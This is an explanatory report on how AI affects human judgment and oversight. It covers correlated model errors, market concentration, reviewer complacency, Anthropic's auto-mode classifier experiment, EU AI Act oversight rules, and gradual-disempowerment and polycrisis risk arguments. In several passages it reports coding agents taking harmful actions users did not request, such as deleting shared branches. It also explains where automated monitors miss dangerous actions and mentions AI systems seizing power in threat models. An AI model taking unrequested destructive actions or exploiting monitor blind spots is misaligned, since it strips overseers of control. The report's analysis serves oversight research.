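*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Other research puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates what the models share, because when an unlikely event happens, nearly every forecast turns out too low, whether or not the forecasters have anything else in common.

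It is less clear whether models converge when a question has no single correct answer. Research on an "Artificial Hivemind" reported that different models give similar answers to creative prompts, and that their metaphors for time fall into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the metaphors and did not find the two groups. They also object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, although any two answers to the same question will have something in common. They think this explains much, but not all, of the similarity. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, and they leave open whether the hivemind exists.

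### How a small lead grows

Markets can become concentrated even if no product is better than the others. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this happens under increasing returns, when each new user makes a product more attractive to the next. In his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer the first and others the second, but all also value a technology more if more people already use it.

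Suppose customers are choosing between two technologies. A customer's natural preference for one adds 10 points to its appeal, and each earlier user adds 0.1 points. Once one technology is more than 100 users ahead, even people who would naturally prefer the other will choose the leader, and so will everyone after them. The winner depends on who happened to arrive early, and may be the technology that would have served people less well in the long run.

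AI systems could benefit from increasing returns, because users supply feedback that helps improve a system, other companies build software around it, and new employees already know how to use it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of outsized influence over public discourse if the best systems come to depend on proprietary data.

But many users of AI can switch, unlike Arthur's customers, who choose once and for all. According to Chen, companies now spread their work over hundreds of models from dozens of providers, and choose for each task by cost, speed, reliability and capability. A lead based only on habit may not last when companies compare models this way.

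Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Five providers with equal shares give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. One provider with 60% and four with 10% each give 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. H is also the chance that two randomly chosen customers have the same provider, which makes it possible to combine market shares with correlated errors. If every model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, the chance that two randomly chosen employers both reject the same one is:

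| Market | Errors of different models independent | Errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal providers (H = 0.20) | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| One large, four small (H = 0.40) | 4.6% | 6.2% |

In this example, a correlation of 0.3 between the models is slightly more harmful than doubling H. A regulator who looked only at market shares would miss the correlation.

Published figures on use often don't translate into market shares. OpenAI's billion users may also use its competitors' assistants. In hiring, Bommasani and colleagues cite a May 2023 figure that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, but a company can use several vendors. Use can also be concentrated within one provider. About 60% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled ran on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the index for Claude's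 models alone was at least 0.36.

### Who holds the influence

In a concentrated market, influence over decisions may come from the provider that trains the model, the institution that deploys it, or a default that no one chose. Knowing that the market is concentrated is not enough to tell which.

AI providers have the most obvious means of shaping many decisions at once. *Position* argues that developers could already train a model to share the values of a techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist or a single-party state's official. It adds that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, and developers must comply or leave the market, so a government can gain control of a provider's influence. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that if a few systems help to form most people's beliefs, their developers' choices of design, training data and objectives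 acquire disproportionate influence. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) predicts that a few institutions, often private, will gain more authority over which knowledge spreads. These arguments describe what providers could do and do not measure what they have done.

The institution that deploys a model can shape it too. Pymetrics trained models for each client on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, whom the client picked as examples of success. An employer who picked 50 cautious people would probably get a model that favours caution, even though pymetrics designed the games and built the model.

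Some effects are unintended. The pymetrics games contain no questions about race, and the company tries to remove bias from every model. Across all positions, its models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold for scrutiny under US guidelines. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

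Training data can have a similar effect on beliefs. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. In a minimal version of such a model, half the population rates a policy at 1 and the other half rates it at 0. The system answers with an average of the two groups' ratings, giving the first group 80% of the weight, and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards that answer in each round. The answer starts at 0.8 and stays there because the first group's fall and the second group's rise cancel out in the weighted average. Everyone's rating eventually approaches 0.8, although the population's average started at 0.5 and nobody learned anything new about the policy.

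The result is the same whether the provider chose the 80% or the first group writes more text online, but the remedy differs. People can ask a provider that chose the weight to justify it, but if the weight came from the data, the provider may not know about it until someone compares the system's answers with what people believed beforehand.

### Accuracy, open models and resistance

A shared model can make fewer mistakes than human recruiters, which is the usual argument for using one, but concentrate them on fewer people. Suppose that recruiters wrongly reject 25% of qualified applicants, each independently, while a shared model rejects the same 10% at every employer. After five applications, a qualified person would average 1.25 wrongful rejections from recruiters and 0.5 from the model. But recruiters would reject only about 1 in 1,000 qualified people all five times, while the model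 would reject 1 in 10 all five times. Whether the model is an improvement depends on how much more harm a fifth rejection does than a first.

Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many interacting ones. They take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm loses the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of independent errors to cancel out. Firms could avoid this loss by combining many algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. Accuracy can also outweigh variety. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when each used one of five recent models from five different companies, although these models' errors were more correlated than the errors of models picked at random.

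Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread control more widely. A provider can't withdraw or alter a copy that an institution already has, and the institution can retrain it. But wider control doesn't guarantee variety. All 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues compared were open-weight, and their errors were still correlated. If thousands of organisations download the same popular model and leave its defaults unchanged, the model's influence is concentrated even though nobody controls it.

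People may also resist AI influence. The eight-week persuasion trial barely changed anyone's view of universal basic income. Spiro looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasts moved slightly towards those of AI models. But they also moved towards what eventually happened, and Spiro found no significant AI influence after adjusting for that.

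The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few people can have made a habit of consulting ChatGPT. The AI forecasts also came from later models, which nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus users had good reason to trust themselves, because their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best AI model. Someone who asks an assistant whether their partner is manipulative has no such record to compare with the assistant's.

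## Erosion of oversight: why human review weakens as systems perform well

The usual safeguard against an AI system's mistakes is a person who can catch them. On the messaging team, that might be a colleague who reads the system's answers to complaints before they go out. The reviewer needs attention, the competence to recognise a bad answer, information about what the system did, and the authority to stop it. A long run of good answers can weaken all four, even if the team never changes its procedure.

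### How good performance weakens review

Engineers met this problem in industrial plants and cockpits decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined plants where a computer controlled the process and a human operator watched for faults. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators therefore won't monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The messaging team's reviewer could likewise tick a box beside each answer without taking in what it says.

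A later review of the evidence, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), distinguishes two effects. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, which leads people to miss problems the aid doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Both effects occur in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so telling a reviewer to be careful will probably achieve little. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55%, even though the information needed to catch the automation's mistake was in front of them.

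Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "complacency", which suggests a fault of character, is often the wrong explanation for the errors people make when using automated decision aids. In their account, many of these errors come from the complex ways people make decisions under uncertainty, and depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the aid. A reviewer who skims routine refund decisions may be using limited time sensibly. If so, a screen that highlights unusual refunds could help more than a reminder to concentrate.

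Reviewers lose competence because the system does the work that would have kept them in practice. The evidence that AI causes deskilling is still mixed, but Bainbridge noticed that automation also demands more skill from operators, because they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

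Good automation can also hide information. An automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault so well that operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control. Similarly, if a customer's record is missing, an AI system might write a polite, vague answer that gives the reviewer no hint of the problem. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also pointed out that a computer can weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow, so the person can judge only whether a decision seems acceptable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

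A good record also makes the authority to stop a system harder to use. Companies install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to overrule it when it is wrong. If the two disagree, the operator has little reason to feel sure. On the messaging team, a reviewer who holds back an answer after 10,000 good ones will have to justify the delay, especially if the team now promises replies within the hour. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. An off switch is much less useful to people who, unlike those operators, can't do the work themselves.

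### An experiment with dangerous commands

The largest recent test of human review comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to it. In Claude Code's newer auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) does most of the reviewing in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier's reviews with those of human users.

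A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

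Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding their review would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise. A person who reviews whatever an automated check lets through may therefore add less protection than their overall catch rate would lead you to expect.

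Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits automation complacency, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers chose at random when the swap happened. If they didn't, the late group may have contained more people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

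Even early in a session, though, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a long run of harmless prompts can explain only a small part of the failures. Some testers may not have understood the command. Others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The result has other limits. Anthropic published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers, and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Each tester saw one dangerous command, chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle ones. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands caught, not safe ones wrongly blocked, so a classifier that blocked every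 command would have scored 100% despite being unusable.

To supplement the experiment, Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model looked for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. It found them in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its share of sessions with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing.

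### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. If Anthropic measured both the same way, the share of prompts that people reject has fallen by more than half.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only those will approve 99.9% of commands. Stronger evidence against carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to say no to it. Part of the difference must come from what people are judging, because a developer can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, while hardly anyone has an opinion about a command that lists files. Rejecting 39% of plans shows that people engage with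 them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Many users have also stopped reviewing some commands altogether. A standing permission is a rule that approves a kind of action in advance, so that no prompt appears. Anthropic gives these figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
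- 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, because such a program can do almost anything a shell command can.
- 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

A standing permission removes more oversight than approving a single prompt without reading it. A user who skips one prompt might still read the next, but a standing permission stops prompts for every action it covers. Users grant it when nothing seems wrong, often to avoid interruptions, which fits the rise in auto-approval among experienced users. Granting it is sometimes reasonable, because a command can do little damage on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value. Anthropic's figures don't show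 how many users work that way.

### Why rare dangers are hard to catch

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A person would catch about 1.4 of them at the testers' rate, and an automated check would catch about 8.9 at the classifier's rate. If the check also flagged 1% of safe actions, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and only about 9 of its 109 flags would be for dangerous actions.

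The share of flags that are real depends on the base rate b, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous. If s is the share of dangerous actions that the check flags and f the share of safe ones it flags, then

share of flags that are real = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

With s at 89% and f at 1%, the formula gives:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
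|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 99 | 47% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

The check is equally good in every row, but as the agent gets safer from one row to the next, each flag becomes less likely to indicate a real danger. In the last row, a person who investigated every flag would find about 112 false alarms for each real danger, and would probably soon expect the next flag to be false. Alarms can therefore make reviewers inattentive, just as permission prompts can.

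According to Anthropic's earlier post, a version of its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, nearly all of them presumably safe, and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. At those rates, if 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would flag about 48 actions, about 8 of them dangerous. The 17% is imprecise because 9 misses out of 52 is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

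Reviewers also get less feedback when dangerous actions are rare. Someone who checks 100 actions a day will see a dangerous one about every ten working days if 10 in 10,000 are dangerous, and about every 100 working days if only one is. If they miss it and nothing visible happens, they will count it as another safe action.

One could reply that weaker review doesn't matter if the system has become safer. What counts is the number of dangerous actions that get through:

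D·(1 − c)

where D is the number the agent attempts and c the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 90% of 10 dangerous actions, one gets through. If the agent then becomes ten times safer and the reviewers stop catching anything, one still gets through, and the whole improvement has gone. But reviewers who caught only 17% to begin with let 8.3 through, and if their rate falls to 5% while the agent becomes ten times safer, fewer than one gets through. The reply is therefore right where review was poor to begin with. Erosion does the most damage where people used to be good at catching errors, and where an organisation still counts on them for the failures it didn't foresee.

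### Handing the review to a model

Replacing human reviewers looks like an easy decision if they catch 14% of dangerous commands and a classifier catches 89%. The classifier doesn't tire over a session, and it removes prompts that few people seem to read. Auto mode also sets aside standing permissions broad enough to allow any program, which gives users with such rules a check they didn't have before. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps.

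When a person approved each command, they also decided what was acceptable. Much of that decision now passes to whoever builds the check. Anthropic describes giving the classifier fixed instructions, the same for every user, on how to interpret actions and what counts as a user's consent. Users can change what the classifier treats as trusted, which kinds of action it blocks, and which exceptions it allows. The defaults include more than twenty blocking rules. An organisation with a security team may adapt the defaults carefully, but many users will probably leave them as they are. Anthropic's view of acceptable risk then applies across thousands of projects whose owners might have chosen differently.

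In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, but the classifier has to infer it from their messages and the agent's actions.

A fault in a central standard, like one in a shared hiring algorithm, is easier to correct for everyone, but it affects every user until someone discovers it. According to the post, the classifier is a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the agent it checks. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision, but this does not remove errors that both models learned in training. Bainbridge asked who would notice if a plant's alarm system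 stopped working properly, and the same question applies to the classifier.

The user's remaining role becomes harder. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then takes over when something unusual is happening, with little recent practice and perhaps hours of work to catch up on. Operators in the plants Bainbridge described were in much the same position when the automatic controls failed.

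Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its earlier post warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of them. The experiment measured typical reviewers in a test environment. How well careful experts review changes to their own systems, and whether they stay careful after a year of sound proposals, has not been measured.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

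European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Together, the two articles touch on everything a reviewer needs:

| Requirement | Rule |
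|---|---|
| Attention | The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias |
| Competence | The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, and support them |
| Information | The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output |
| Authority | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system, and the deployer must give them the necessary authority |

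The rules on authority are the most concrete, since an inspector can check whether a stop button exists and who may press it. The rule on attention is the weakest. It requires awareness of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent that bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how long a reviewer has for each case.

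For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias affects teams, so the two reviewers may not be independent.

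Neither article clearly ensures that reviewers stay competent. Deployers must assign people with the necessary competence, which arguably excludes a reviewer whose skill has lapsed. But the articles don't require deployers to test reviewers, let them practise without the system or record how many errors they catch. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they delete the logs after that, nobody can use them to compare a reviewer's decisions today with those of two years ago.

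The World Economic Forum article similarly criticises Article 14, together with the Act's rule on AI literacy in Article 4, for largely assuming a stable relationship between human competence and what machines can do. A law that guarantees someone the ability to intervene can't guarantee that they will know when to. The article also claims that many overseers today could no longer do the work without AI. This goes beyond its evidence, mainly benchmark scores and illustrations, but its criticism of the legal text doesn't depend on that claim.

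The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, loosened the rule on literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment also postponed both oversight articles, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were late:

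| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An unchanged system that a private company bought in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 indefinitely, including in later years, when its reviewers have had the most time to lose their skills.

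### Ways to keep reviewers effective

The gap between prompts and plans suggests asking people for fewer, larger decisions. If a developer can read 20 requests a day carefully and 200 arrive, at most 10% get a careful reading. If the agent groups the same work into 20 plans, the developer can read them all carefully. But a plan can hide a dangerous step. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server that the user may have wanted to keep. Someone could easily approve a plan with that wording. Approvals work better if they name the irreversible steps, which would also give an automated check clearer evidence of consent.

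An organisation can also plant test cases, such as a fake dangerous command or a complaint answer with a deliberate error. If 10 in 10,000 items are dangerous and the organisation plants another 90, reviewers will see a dangerous or planted item about once in every 100 items instead of once in every 1,000. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting cases is practical and can be harmless if only the text changes, but each tester saw only one planted command, so it doesn't show whether planting more would have kept them alert. Planted cases can serve as a monitoring indicator too.

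Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's. An organisation could reduce this problem by telling reviewers straight after each test that the error was planted, so that they don't count it against the system.

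The half-hour limit on vigilance and the decline after 50 prompts are reasons to rotate reviewers before their attention fades, so that fresh reviewers check more of the work. But Bainbridge also described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a reviewer can concentrate for 30 minutes but first needs 15 to understand the case, preparation takes a third of their time, or half if they need 30. Rotation therefore suits short, separate items such as customer messages better than a long coding task. It also would not have been enough for Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

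The best-supported remedy is to give people some of the work back. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers have established empirically that returning control to operators from time to time can prevent complacency, and the paper's computer model of human performance reproduces this effect. The evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so applying it to AI review is an extrapolation. It need not conflict with the finding that simple practice does not overcome complacency, because doing the task by hand is a different experience from spending more hours monitoring.

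Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that is impossible. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute, because people understand and remember little of what they never use. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended that simulators teach general strategies for handling unfamiliar faults. The messaging team could have its reviewer answer every twentieth complaint without seeing the system's draft, then compare the reply with the draft. That would slow 5% of the replies, but it would keep the reviewer in practice and might reveal errors that had looked fine in a finished draft.

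## Whether the effects can combine into a lasting loss of human influence

Normalisation, dependency, concentration of influence and weaker oversight might each level off on their own, but they could reinforce one another. On the messaging team, a reviewer who no longer writes replies gets worse at spotting bad ones. More bad replies go out unnoticed, so the system's record looks better than it is. The team leader trusts that record and gives the system more work, which leaves the reviewer with even less practice.

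### Links among the four effects

Each of the four effects could strengthen any of the other three, which makes twelve possible links. In the table, "partly measured" means that researchers have observed part of the link, "plausible" means that the mechanism is clear but nobody has shown one change leading to the other, and "conjectural" means that there is only an argument for the link. Researchers do not appear to have observed any of the links in full.

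| From | To | How | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Weaker oversight | People stop checking what has always gone well | Partly measured |
| Dependency | Weaker oversight | Reviewers who are out of practice miss errors | Partly measured |
| Concentration | Weaker oversight | A model that checks another model's work makes the same mistakes | Partly measured |
| Weaker oversight | Normalisation | Failures that nobody notices count as successes | Plausible |
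| Weaker oversight | Dependency | Unchecked tasks are easy to hand over, so people practise less | Plausible |
| Weaker oversight | Concentration | Organisations replace human reviewers with a provider's automated check | Plausible |
| Normalisation | Dependency | Handing over a task becomes routine and nobody practises it | Plausible |
| Normalisation | Concentration | Asking the same assistant becomes a habit, so it shapes more decisions | Plausible |
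| Dependency | Concentration | Switching costs keep customers with the largest supplier | Plausible |
| Dependency | Normalisation | Nobody remembers how well people did the work by hand | Conjectural |
| Concentration | Normalisation | One provider's default settings become usual practice everywhere | Conjectural |
| Concentration | Dependency | No firm is left that still works without the system and could teach others | Conjectural |

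The evidence for the first three links is incomplete. Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve more of its actions, but this may be because they have become better at supervising it. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems did worse at auditing, though other differences between the auditors could explain that. Nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, but they were not reviewing another system's actions.

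All three of these links end in weaker oversight. A loop also needs links from weaker oversight back to the other effects, and there is hardly any evidence for those. One of them, however, follows almost directly from arithmetic. If reviewers catch 14% of a system's errors and nothing else reveals the rest, the team will record only about one in seven failures.

Even if the loop is complete, the loss may level off. Suppose a 10-point loss of skill weakens review and increases delegation, which causes a further loss of 3 points. At that ratio, the next round adds about 1 point, and the total settles near 14. The loss keeps growing only if each round adds at least as much as the one before, and nobody has measured how much a round adds.

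Two effects can also do more damage together without strengthening each other. Five claims offices like the one that kept 20 of its 50 people would each handle 1,000 claims a day with an AI system and 400 without it. If each office had its own supplier and one supplier failed, the five offices together would still handle 4,400 claims a day, or 88% of the usual number. If they all shared the supplier that failed, they would handle 2,000, or 40%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity's resilience has likewise depended historically on its many parts failing in different ways and at different times.

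Sharma and colleagues suggest how distorted judgments in single conversations might add up across an economy. If teams of people and AI produced work faster and more cheaply than people alone, competition would favour those teams even if their work reflected human values less well. A growing share of important work would then move away from what people value. The researchers' conversation data cannot show whether such teams exist or outcompete people working alone.

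### The accumulative hypothesis

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing about how AI could cause one imagines a decisive event, in which a superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and nobody can stop it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes that a catastrophe could also build gradually. Under this accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems society relies on, until an event those systems could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

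Kasirzadeh treats the world as a network of connected economic, political and military systems. Different AI systems first cause local disruptions, which spread through only some of the connections, whereas a superintelligence could affect almost the whole network at once. Disruptions from different sources then amplify one another. As they accumulate, the network loses its ability to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade.

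Suppose a country's institutions can absorb a shock of size 50, and a shock of size 30 hits them every few years. They recover each time. If a decade of small disruptions reduces what they can absorb to 25, they will collapse at the next shock of 30, although it is no larger than the earlier ones.

The conclusion depends mainly on the loss of self-correction, which in the stock equation means that the share d that fades each month shrinks as the stock S grows. If d stayed the same, S would level off under a steady stream of disruptions, and the collapse would need another cause.

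Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts eventually grow into larger wars.

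Attackers, forgers and repressive governments, rather than compliant actions, cause much of the damage in this scenario. Compliant actions could still make the collapse more likely by reducing fallback capacity. For example, a hospital that has lost its manual procedures will cope worse with a blackout.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

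Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring. But Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of these feedbacks. Until someone specifies a threshold, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because any stable period could be the slow part of a decline.

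### A polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a related argument into three claims. First, AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Second, these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, as in the synergistic model with a large k. Third, the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

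Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that in the coming decades no single actor will dominate the world, change will stay slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent will have insatiable goals. These assumptions rule out the usual takeover stories as a starting point, though a takeover could still happen later.

The argument for the second claim is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, much as the peaks of Covid left the British health system with little to spare. Rich people have the most power to act, but they may have less reason to than others because they can protect themselves from many of the harms. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

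Bales describes three ways in which a weakened society could reach catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Organisations could hand most decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind, until competition between AI systems steers society instead of people. Finally, AI systems could seize power more easily than they could in a well-functioning society.

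Bales claims only that each step is plausible enough to deserve further study, and compares this to the way NASA considers how a mission might fail. Bales sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defence against cyberattacks, and notes that harms can offset each other, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other damage. The paper therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a polycrisis is. Bales gives no probabilities, but if three claims each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%. At 20% each, it would be 0.8%.

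### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose their influence while institutions keep running smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue for this possibility in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises their case as six claims in *Gradual disempowerment*, which in simplified form are:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests reasonably well.
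2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumer demand and the systems' need for human work and thinking.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles in these systems.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could therefore gradually lose their influence over all of them, perhaps permanently.

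The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. Because companies need workers, people earn wages they can spend and have some say in how companies run. If AI does the work, they lose both. In culture, ideas that stopped people from being productive or staying alive have tended to die out with the groups that held them. That limit no longer applies once AI produces most of the goods and much of the culture. Governments also have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer need.

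Pressure in one of these areas can spread to the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence laws and the media, and the media can persuade people that handing more decisions to AI is sensible. A government that depends less on its citizens can then make rules that suit those companies.

People could lose influence permanently without any AI system disobeying them. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, so their rivals adopt them too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better business strategy. By then the company depends on the AI, and the board's authority to overrule it is of little practical use. The systems may also pursue measures of success, such as profit or viewing time, that don't quite match what is good for people.

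The conclusion depends heavily on the third and fifth claims. AI directly removes only one support in the second claim, the need for people's work. Retired people do no paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote, own savings and have working relatives. For everyone to lose influence, the loss of work would also have to weaken votes and property rights.

The fifth claim is meant to explain how that happens, but connections between systems can either weaken or protect human influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) and the discussion below it, Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another serving people, given that they start out doing so fairly well. For example, voters could tax AI companies before those companies grew strong enough to prevent it. Whether such checks work depends on how fast each side gains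 strength, and the argument includes no measurements of that.

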